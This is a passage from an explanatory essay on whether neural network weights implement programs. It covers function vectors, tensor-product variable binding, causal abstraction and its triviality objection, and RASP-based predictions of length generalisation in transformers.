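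| Model | No examples (%) | With function vector (%) | Shuffled examples (%) | With function vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vectors also work in ordinary prose. GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with "tous les jours" when the translation vector was added.

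A function vector works differently from the (2, 0) of the toy example. It can trigger tasks such as producing antonyms, which no fixed addition can do. Its effect also falls sharply when it is added in the late layers. If the vector itself moved the stream from "hot" to "cold", it would have no obvious reason to need many layers afterwards. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers nonlinear computation in those layers, and they compare it to a function reference, a value that a program passes around to specify which function to call. In a program description, the vector therefore identifies a step but does not explain how the network performs it.

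### How well the vectors combine

If tasks behave like vectors, sums of them should give new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item, then calculated

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

which should make the model answer "Paris". They made the same calculation for seven other tasks. In GPT-J, the accuracies on all available queries were:

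| Task on the last item | Ten examples (%) | Extracted vector (%) | Vector from the sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise its first letter only | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Capitalise it | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Give the country's capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Name the company that makes the product | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Put the verb in the past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Make the noun plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Give the antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
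| Translate it into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

On three tasks, GPT-J did better with the vector sum than with ten worked examples. It seems able to pick out the last item and to recall capitals, but has trouble working out from examples that it should do both. On verbs and plurals, the model got about 90% right from examples and under 30% from the sum, and on antonyms and translation the sum hardly worked at all. Choosing an item and transforming it are therefore separable parts of some tasks in this model, but we can't yet predict from the vectors which tasks those will be.

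In a later paper, *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025), Bu, Huang and colleagues ask why training would produce addition. They study a simplified transformer with one attention layer, whose output the network normalises and adds to the query. In their data, as in the toy example, a word and its answer share one component ("Polish") and differ along another ("capital"), which is at right angles to the first. They prove that gradient descent on question-and-answer sentences finds the addition with arbitrarily small error. Training on bare word–answer pairs instead makes the network memorise the individual words.

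The theorem shows that training can produce vector addition when the data already have the right geometry. The vectors for capitals in GPT-2 Medium have roughly this geometry, but Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some kinds of factual recall with one-token answers.

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, look for algebra in a few directions of the stream instead of the whole of it. In six models of 6 to 32 billion parameters, they found the 30 directions along which the stream varies most while the model reads five worked examples and a query. Along each direction, every token has a single coordinate. They tested whether the coordinate of an example's answer, $a$, is a weighted sum of those of its query, $q$, and the separator between them, $s$:

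$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma$$

The fit along the best directions explained between 65% and 99% of the variation in $a$, depending on the model and the task, but at most 2% with shuffled answers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the answers in the regression come from the worked examples, so they are already in the prompt and the model didn't have to calculate them. A direction that only tracked a token's position in the prompt would also give a good fit, and shuffling would destroy that fit too.

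Lee and Vijayan also intervened by doubling the stream's coordinates along the three best-fitting directions, at the last token and in five layers. This changed the answers of three older models in at least 96% of cases, while an equally large change along the three worst-fitting directions changed them in 1–25%. In Google's newer Gemma 3, doubling the best-fitting coordinates changed about 70% of answers on two tasks, but only 9% when the question was which company makes a product. The best-fitting directions clearly affect the answers of most of these models, but the test only counted whether the answer changed. If the model really solves the task by the equation, a researcher should be able to use the equation to choose the new answer in advance, as Merullo and colleagues did with Beijing.

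### Symbolic rules made of vectors

The additions so far handle one word and one relation. Many programs also have to track which thing has which role. Adding the vectors for "cat" and "dog" loses this information, because the sum is the same whether the cat chased the dog or the dog chased the cat.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in the 1980s, which Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, apply to transformers. It gives a vector to every role ("the chaser") and to every filler ("cat"). To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the role's vector by every number in the filler's, which produces a grid. The grids for all the bindings then add up to one:

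$$T = \sum_i r_i^{\top} f_i$$

Let the chaser be $r_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the chased $r_2 = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$, and let "cat" be (1, 0) and "dog" (0, 1). For "the cat chased the dog",

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.8 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Read row by row, this matrix is a single vector of four numbers, none of which is reserved for the chaser. Multiplying by the chaser's role vector still recovers the chaser exactly: $r_1 T = (0.36 + 0.64,\ -0.48 + 0.48) = (1, 0)$, which is "cat". This works because the two role vectors are at right angles, which cancels the chased animal, and have length one, which keeps the chaser at its original scale. Adding $r_1^{\top}(f - r_1 T)$ to $T$ replaces the chaser with a new filler $f$ and leaves the other role's filler unchanged.

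Smolensky and colleagues use variables of this kind to run a classic form of symbolic program made of production rules, each with a condition and an action. Each layer of their network holds one rule. An attention head's query and key test the condition, and its value vector carries out the action by overwriting variables.

One task is to infer a pattern from a single example. The example turns "B V D E" into "D E V B", and the network must do the same to "F G H V K L". A first set of rules labels the parts of each string. A symbol that occurs in both strings, here V, is a divider, and the symbols between dividers form fields. A second set writes the answer. If the last symbol written was K, a rule copies the symbol that comes right after K in the same field of the new string, which gives L. No symbol in that field follows L, so other rules identify which field comes next in the example's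 answer and copy the start of the matching field. The result is "K L V F G H".

The network completed every test prompt correctly, including 1,000 from each of three sets with unfamiliar words, longer fields, or more fields. Trained networks did poorly on those sets. The language can express any computable function, given unlimited space and repetition.

This work involved no training, however, and Smolensky and colleagues stress that their results concern what transformers can compute, not what they learn. The software also gives every variable its own slot, as Tracr does, although they show mathematically that overlapping roles like those above would also work. Searching a trained model for separate slots would miss variables stored in overlapping form.

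Their network also has two features that keep its symbols distinct, unlike an ordinary transformer. Attention copies only from a position that matches the query perfectly, and a further step after each layer resets each variable to a single value, so that old and new values never blend. GPT-2 has neither feature, and its vectors can hold any mixture of values.

### Chollet's vector programs

Chollet's account centres on this blending. Word2vec learned a few simple transformations, such as the one from singular to plural. He argues in the same essay that a large language model learns millions of far more complex ones, such as rewriting a text in the style of Shakespeare. He calls these "vector programs", by which he means highly nonlinear functions from the space of vectors to itself.

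Chollet describes a language model as a database of programs and a prompt as a query to it, and offers this as one useful mental model among several. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite… in the style of" select the program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. On this view, the programs form a continuous space, so "lyrically rephrase this text" retrieves a slightly different program nearby. Prompt engineering is then a search for the wording that retrieves the best program.

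The toy example shows how such a program differs from a symbolic one. Adding half the capital vector, (1, 0), to Poland changes the stream to (0, 2), which scores 4 for both "Poland" and "Warsaw", so the model would choose each about half the time. A symbolic instruction such as `capital("Poland")` either runs or doesn't, and a programmer can say exactly which inputs it covers. A vector program has no such boundary and changes gradually into neighbouring programs. Any point between two programs is also a program, though it may not do anything sensible.

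Task vectors and function vectors support part of this account, since they show that a prompt can put the network into a compact state that determines what it does with the next input. They are weaker evidence for a smooth space of programs. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task from different examples, and the vectors formed a separate cluster for each task. Most of the sums of vectors that Todd and colleagues tried gave an unreliable program.

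### Does a store of vector programs generalise?

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a trained network as a large curve fitted to data. Such a curve can interpolate well between data points, but nothing constrains it far from them. He therefore expects only "local generalization" from deep networks, and writes that a language model cannot solve a problem that has no direct equivalent in its training data.

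Chollet's examples include early versions of ChatGPT, which answered that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the familiar trick question uses one kilo of each. Another is transformers that add numbers with high but never perfect accuracy, even after training on hundreds of thousands of examples. He argues that a chain of continuous transformations suits perception but is a poor fit for discrete steps like carrying a digit.

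Smolensky's network and ALTA's compiled adder both follow discrete rules exactly using matrix arithmetic, so continuity can't fully explain the difficulty. The difficulty must come largely from training, and Chollet allows for this when he says that a suitable network may exist but not be learnable. In the ALTA experiments, trained networks failed on strings with more ones than any in their training data, which fits that version of his argument well.

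"Near the training data" is also hard to define. Sentences about Poland and China share few words, but the network uses one vector to handle both countries, so the sentences are close in terms of its computation. Unless researchers choose a measure of distance beforehand, they can explain any success by saying that the problem was close to the training data.

Chollet devised a test, ARC-AGI, that avoids some of this vagueness. Each puzzle uses coloured grids to show a few examples of a rule that should be new to the solver. In December 2024 he reported in a post for the ARC Prize that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, compared with 5% for the earlier GPT-4o. In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version.

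Mathematics has since provided more demanding cases. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November after working on it with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).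 Both problems had been open, so the training data can't have contained a proof of either. It is therefore false that current AI systems are helpless without a direct equivalent in their training data.

But these systems write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so they can try an approach, check it and drop it. In his post on o3, Chollet described this as a search for programs written in natural language, and he regarded it as a real departure from earlier models that only fetched stored programs. Their successes are therefore compatible with his view of a single forward pass.

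These proofs don't confirm Chollet's view either. The same network writes each step, and the steps have to be useful in a proof that nobody has written before. Each step may be familiar and only their combination new, which would fit his view, or a single pass through the network may generalise further than he thinks. A finished proof looks the same in both cases, so deciding between them requires evidence about what the network computes inside one pass.

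## What it takes for weights to implement a program

Different procedures can give the same outputs, as the counting and flipping programs do. A network that correctly adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*, might compute *a* + *b* first, compute *b* + *c* first, or look up the answer in a table of 1,000 rows. On larger tasks, people can test only a sample of the inputs, and a table and an algorithm can agree on that sample but differ elsewhere. Decompilation has the same limit when researchers judge an extracted program only by how often its outputs match the network's.

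A researcher can train a small model, called a probe, to predict *a* + *b* from the network's internal state, but the probe can succeed even if the later layers never use the sum. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. To show that a network uses *a* + *b*, a researcher has to change that value inside the network and observe how the output responds.

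### Swapping one intermediate value

Geiger and colleagues do this with an interchange intervention. For example, suppose a program computes S = *a* + *b* and then S + *c*. On a base input of (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On a source input of (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If the program runs on the base input again with S replaced by its value from the source, it must return 9 + 3 = 12.

The researcher then does the same to the network to test whether the vector at some location L holds S. They run the network on both inputs, copy the vector at L from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers finish. If L holds S and those layers use it as the program does, the network also outputs 12.

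One pair of inputs proves little, however. If L held *b* + *c* instead, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) separates the two cases:

| What L holds | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 13 |
| The total, or a row number in a table | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

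The hypothesis therefore requires a match for every base input $x$ and every source input $x'$:

$$C^{S \leftarrow x'}(x) = N^{L \leftarrow x'}(x)$$

$C$ is the program, $N$ is the network, and the superscript marks which value comes from the source. With three digits there are a million pairs, so researchers usually sample some of them and report the percentage that match, called the interchange accuracy.

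Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct labels come from an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step. A network based on BERT, an early transformer from Google, got 88.5% of the test examples right, and an older type of network got 46.3%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the structure of the algorithm and that the older network did not.

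### Causal abstraction

The theory behind this test, causal abstraction, treats the program and the network as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. To show that the program is an abstraction of the network, one gives each program variable its own group of network variables and a function that translates the group's values into the program variable's. Some neurons may belong to no group. The translation must then satisfy

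$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the program, $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the program, and $\tau$ translates the network's whole state. In words, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing the program. Interchange interventions check this only for values that some input actually produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines this weaker relation separately, as interchange abstraction.

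*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a program with four inputs. The program checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then checks whether those two answers agree. In a hand-built network for this task, two neurons compute max(0, $x_1 - x_2$) and max(0, $x_2 - x_1$). Both are zero if the first two inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive otherwise. The two neurons therefore encode the program's first answer together, but not individually.

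Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In a network trained on the same task, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the program's variables, but they did find a match after rotating the space of neuron values. Suppose, for example, that two neurons hold S along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and *c* along (−0.8, 0.6), and that the next layer adds S and *c*. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives the neurons the values (−0.6, 4.2), and the source (4, 5, 6) gives them (0.6, 10.8). Copying only the first neuron from the source produces an output of 5.76, and copying only the second produces 15.24. After a rotation that lines up the axes with S and *c*, the two states become (3, 3) and (9, 6). Replacing the base's first number with the source's then gives (9, 3), which rotates back to (3, 9) and produces the right output, 12.

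Nobody knows the correct rotation in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns it. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the swaps produce the program's answers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to variables that share neurons in this way. It also allows for approximate abstraction, since a trained network seldom matches a program perfectly.

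### The triviality objection

Distributed alignment search involves training, which creates a problem. If the map from network states to program variables is flexible enough, training may teach the map to do the task. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what follows if the map can be any invertible function. Their objection runs as follows:

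1. A network implements a program if some invertible map from its states to the program's variables makes every interchange intervention come out as the program says.
2. The map may be as complicated as we like.
3. If a network solves a task, such a map exists for every program that solves the same task and fits inside the network.
4. The network therefore implements all these programs, so the claim that it implements one of them says almost nothing about it.

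The third step is a theorem, which Sutter and colleagues prove from five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as finite texts can.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different states.
- In every layer, there are enough states that lead to each possible output.
- The program's variables can be matched to neurons in the order of computation, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
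- The network gives the right answer on every input.

None of these is far-fetched. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

In the addition example, take a network that computes *b* + *c* first, and suppose we want to show that it computes *a* + *b* first. Its state on (1, 2, 3) differs from its state on any other input, so we can define a map that sends this state to the number 3 for S and a label for the input (1, 2, 3). An interchange then replaces the 3 with 9. No real input produces S = 9 with the label (1, 2, 3), so we can choose which network state this combination maps back to, and we choose one from which the network outputs 12. If we do this for every combination, all the interchanges succeed, but only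 because we put the additions into the map.

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps made from invertible neural networks, to test whether such maps can be found in practice as well as proved to exist. For a small network with random weights, these maps reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% on the equality task. For a trained version of the network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps showed no such difference. The linear results alone would suggest that the program's variables are harder to find in the third layer.

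They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. In one prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed program chooses the name using a single variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With complex maps, interchange accuracy was perfect on untrained models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. Random weights contain no procedure for choosing names, so the map must have supplied it, using the information about the input that remains in the model's state.

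The maps did not work for a third program for the equality task, which copies the first input and then computes the answer. Its interchange accuracy stayed around 50% with every map tested, probably because the maps were too small.

Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 raised an earlier form of this problem, as Geiger, Harding and Icard recount. They argued that implementation is trivial if it only requires a mapping from a system's states to a program's states. Chalmers replied that a program's state has parts, and that a system must have corresponding parts with the same causal relations. Causal abstraction makes this stricter requirement precise, but the theorem shows that even this requirement is trivial to meet when the map is unrestricted.

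### Allowing only simple maps

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear functions, for which the theorem's construction no longer works. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to perfect interchange accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Both results are expected if the test detects something the model has learned.

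Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information in a form such maps can find. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe an exception in small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude, so a linear map would miss these variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model in 2025, but the linear restriction makes such cases harder to find. If researchers relax it, they must decide how much complexity to allow, and Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to do so. Researchers studying probes faced the same question and never resolved it.

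A linear map can also produce a variable that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose that this neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that a second coordinate produces "is" below zero and "are" above it. Both words are singular, so both have −0.5 on the second coordinate:

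- "man": (−1, −0.5)
- "woman": (1, −0.5)

If a researcher swaps the two states' components along the diagonal direction, (1, 1), the state for "man" receives the component for "woman" and becomes (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The only connection between the subject's gender and the plural verb is the direction the researcher chose, but the result makes it look as if gender controls whether the verb is plural.

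They call such a variable a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, even if the network never connects the two. They prove that when the inputs are separated clearly enough, some invertible linear map always combines such directions into a variable that passes the test. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. In Pythia-1b, a language model that handles grammatical agreement well, they trained a map that made the subject's gender control the verb in this way.

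That example is harmless because nobody would propose such a rule. The other main example is the carry in two-digit addition, which researchers had proposed as a variable. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rotations alone could not make these swaps work reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear function of two coordinates could.

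Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed those two dimensions from the model's residual stream. Its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model can add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. They also trained maps that made the same "carry" change the answer by amounts other than ten. These results are strong evidence against this particular variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still represent the carry in another, perhaps non-linear, form.

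High interchange accuracy with a linear map is not enough to show that a network's weights implement a program. Researchers also need to check whether the network depends on the program's variable when nobody intervenes.

### Requiring the map to carry over to new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond differently. They accept that a network implements every program for which a suitable map exists, because the map would, in principle, let someone control the network in the program's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should help us predict what the network will do in cases we haven't examined, so a good map must hold in those cases too.

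Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the child should be able to do the same with arrows once they can tell up from down. Failure would suggest that the child has no general notion of sameness. The corresponding test for a network is to fit a map on some inputs and check whether interchange interventions that use it still produce the outputs the program predicts on quite different inputs.

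Sutter and colleagues found some support for this approach in the task with Juana and Kristi. When the training and test prompts used entirely different names, the learned map had low interchange accuracy on the test prompts. But their maps generalised to ordinary held-out data, even for networks with random weights. Holding back examples of the same kind is therefore too weak a test. The new inputs have to differ in a way that would expose a map that had merely learned the task.

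Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite Huang and colleagues, who predicted a model's answers to changed versions of a question, such as whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency is different. Variables they had located with linear maps helped them make these predictions.

This reply makes "the network implements this program" a weak claim. The description's explanatory value matters more, and that depends on which new cases someone wants to predict. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between systems and tasks, so they offer no general rule. The reply also makes it harder to use a program to explain generalisation, because researchers must already know that the description holds on some new inputs before they accept it.

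### Many descriptions can pass the same tests

A network can have several incompatible descriptions even when the maps are simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the descriptions of networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "*x* or *y*, but not both" and "*x* without *y*, or *y* without *x*".

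They searched in two ways. First, they looked for parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for logic gates consistent with each remaining neuron's activity, and found 45,543 interpretations, an average of 535.8 per part. Second, they started with two candidate programs and tested where in the network their variables might be. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each program.

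As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Choosing the simplest description still left more than one candidate.

These counts partly overstate the problem because they include the same program at different places in the network. Those differences don't matter to someone who only wants to know which program the network runs, but two different programs also passed perfectly. XOR is also an easy task, since a description has to fit only four combinations of inputs. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer descriptions, at least up to four gates. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone, so increasing a network's size doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Nobody can run this exhaustive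 search on a language model.

Méloux and colleagues point out that people may not need a unique description if they only want to predict or control a network. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. The XOR programs likewise agree on every input. But when a task's inputs can be any length, two programs can agree on all the tested inputs and disagree on longer ones, so it matters which of them describes the network.

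### When two descriptions are equivalent

Even if a network has many acceptable descriptions, we can still ask whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two descriptions are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their practical test can compare two networks even when nobody knows what program either one runs.

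The test first makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, so the variants should run the same program as the original. It then measures how well a linear function can convert one network's internal states into another's. If the two original networks run different programs, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other network. If they run the same program, each should resemble its own variants more in only about half of the comparisons. Sun and Toneva turn the results into a score called congruity, which is near 0 when the programs differ and near 1 when they are the same.

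They checked this score on networks with known programs. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks from each. Networks with the same program had high congruity. The sorting programs scored 0.43 on average against one another, but only 0.01 against the counting programs. The score seems to reflect broad similarities between programs as well as exact matches.

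Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for the task of choosing the right name. Sun and Toneva's congruity scores agree with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the description to a larger one that works the same way.

The test does not identify the shared program, and it may miss similarities that a linear comparison of states cannot capture. Its definition of equivalence also depends on which maps are allowed when deciding whether a network implements a description. Sun and Toneva note that allowing every possible map brings back the triviality result, in which almost any network implements almost any description, so the test could no longer tell networks apart.

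## Short programs and generalisation to longer inputs

If two programs agree on short strings and disagree on long ones, a network's answers on long strings are evidence about which one it learned. Transformers trained to sort short lists can often sort longer ones, but those trained on short sums usually can't add longer numbers. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed predicting whether a transformer will generalise to longer inputs on a task by writing a program for the task in a suitable dialect of RASP and checking whether it is short.

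### The conjecture

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer which has learned its training data almost perfectly is likely to work on longer inputs if

- a single setting of the weights can do the task at every length;
- someone can write that solution as a simple program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP;
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then goes wrong elsewhere.

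The conjecture comes from a guess that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data, but it doesn't depend on that guess. Zhou and colleagues call the conjecture "phenomenological" and don't claim that the learned weights resemble the program's, so it concerns only how networks behave.

RASP-L (L for "learnable") excludes operations that weights could implement at one length but that would be hard to learn for all lengths. For example, the two-line RASP program for reversing a string computes `length - indices - 1`. A transformer represents a position by a learned vector, and vectors that support this subtraction on strings of 20 tokens may not support it on strings of 50. RASP-L programs may therefore only compare two positions or step to the next or previous one. All other values must be whole numbers that fit into eight bits, so any function of one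 value is a table with 256 entries, which an MLP can memorise. Counts have the same restrictions as positions, because counting all the tokens so far gives the position. RASP-L also extends RASP by letting attention return the largest or smallest of the selected values as well as their average.

Zhou and colleagues concede that some of these rules look contrived. The rules also forbid comparing two separate counts, but the paper's own program for finding the more common of two digits makes that comparison.

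### Counting, copying and adding

The experiments used ordinary transformers with learned position vectors. During training, the researchers packed several examples into each input and shifted them by random amounts, so that every position vector received some training. An answer counted as correct only if every token in it was right.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
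| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained up to 50, almost perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent token | Yes | Trained up to 10, about half right at 60 |
| Copy a string of distinct tokens | Yes | Trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | Yes | Trained up to 35, strong at 50 |
| Copy a string made of two symbols | None found | Fails |
| Add two numbers | None found | No better than chance five tokens past the training length |
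| Odd or even number of 1s | None found | No better than chance five tokens past the training length |

In the counting task, the prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. A program for this copies the first number, repeatedly adds one to the last number written, and stops when it reaches the second number. When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks didn't generalise at all. The third condition explains this, because a program that always stops after a fixed number of steps would also fit such data.

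Zhou and colleagues also fed the counting networks random numbers in place of a proper count. The networks almost always added one to the latest number, whatever came before it, even on sequences longer than those in training. Networks trained on shorter sequences stopped less reliably, with some ending too early and others continuing past the second number. They seem to have learned the program's main step well but its stopping rule badly, though this test, too, measures only outputs.

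Addition is hard to write in RASP-L for two reasons. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts at the last digits, but the network has to write the first digit first. It also has to work out which digits belong together, which takes arithmetic on positions. Zhou and colleagues changed the format of the problem to remove both obstacles. They put matching letters in front of matching digits and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became

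a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9

The network can now find a pair of digits by their letter and work out the carry from the digit it has just written. On sums with the longest possible chain of carries, most networks were perfect at 50 digits once they had trained on sums longer than 40 digits. Networks that had the letters but wrote the answer forwards failed on the same sums unless long chains of carries were common in the training data. A similar change worked for parity. When networks wrote down the running parity after each 1, every network trained on up to 40 digits was perfect at 50.

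These results support the conjecture better than the table does. Hindsight could influence the decision to label a task "hard" because nobody found a short program for it, whereas here the researchers used the language to choose a change, and performance improved as predicted. They also correctly predicted that writing out intermediate steps would make it harder for networks to find the most frequent token, because those steps need a longer program than the answer does.

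Transformers can fail to generalise to longer inputs even when a short program solves the task. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, to swap the two letters, and to reverse the string. The RASP programs for these tasks are one to three lines long. The training strings had 21 to 30 letters in some experiments and 31 to 40 in others, and the networks failed as soon as the strings got longer than that. When copying or swapping, they usually began correctly but stopped too soon.

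This doesn't refute the conjecture, because a network that always stops by the fortieth letter fits that training data perfectly. The RASP programs also describe an easier task, because the programs for copying and swapping handle each letter in place, while the networks had to write out a new string one letter at a time and predict where it ends.

### Proving that no program exists

Failing to find a short program doesn't show that there isn't one. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, therefore used a smaller language that they could prove things about, C-RASP (the C stands for "counting"). At each position, a C-RASP program computes counts and truth values. It can check which token is there, combine truth values with "and" and "not", count the positions so far where something is true, and add, subtract or compare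 counts. Huang and colleagues extended the language so that a program can also refer to a nearby position, such as the one before, and to a repeating pattern, such as every second position.

For example, this program checks whether a string contains "ab". On "babb" it computes:

| Step | b | a | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the previous token an a? | no | no | yes | no |
| Is this a b that follows an a? | no | no | yes | no |
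| How many of these so far? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is there at least one? | no | no | yes | **yes** |

The last entry in the bottom row is the answer.

A C-RASP program can count the 1s in a string, but Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can check whether the count is even. ALTA's seven-rule program for this task is consistent with the proof because it uses one more layer for each extra digit, while a C-RASP program has a fixed number of steps.

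They also prove that networks of the kind C-RASP describes can't copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of any length. The proof relies on a limit to how much information can pass from the first half of an input to the second. Suppose the first half is 1,000 random binary digits. Information about them reaches later positions only through a fixed number of summaries, which are essentially counts. A count of up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so twenty counts carry about 200 bits, but an exact copy needs 1,000. A network with more counts could copy a string of this length but would fail at some greater length, because the number of bits in a count grows only with the logarithm of the length.

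### What an idealised learner would do

For tasks that have a C-RASP program, Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs. For each length $n$, the learner starts with all transformers that have room for $n$ tokens and are right on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. From these it picks a transformer $T_n$ whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the greatest lower bound for the group. Complexity is the sum of the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends on position alone and reaches far across the text. Beyond some length $N_0$, every $T_n$ is right on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens, although the learner checked only inputs of up to half that length.

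The proof considers a task that one algorithm solves at every length. The learner never chooses an algorithm more complex than that one, so it has only finitely many candidates. Each incorrect candidate fails on some input, so once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure for each, only correct algorithms remain.

Real training differs from this in several ways:

- The learner sees every input up to a given length. Real training uses a sample.
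- It finds a nearly simplest solution among all possible transformers. Gradient descent follows a path from its starting point and may end up elsewhere.
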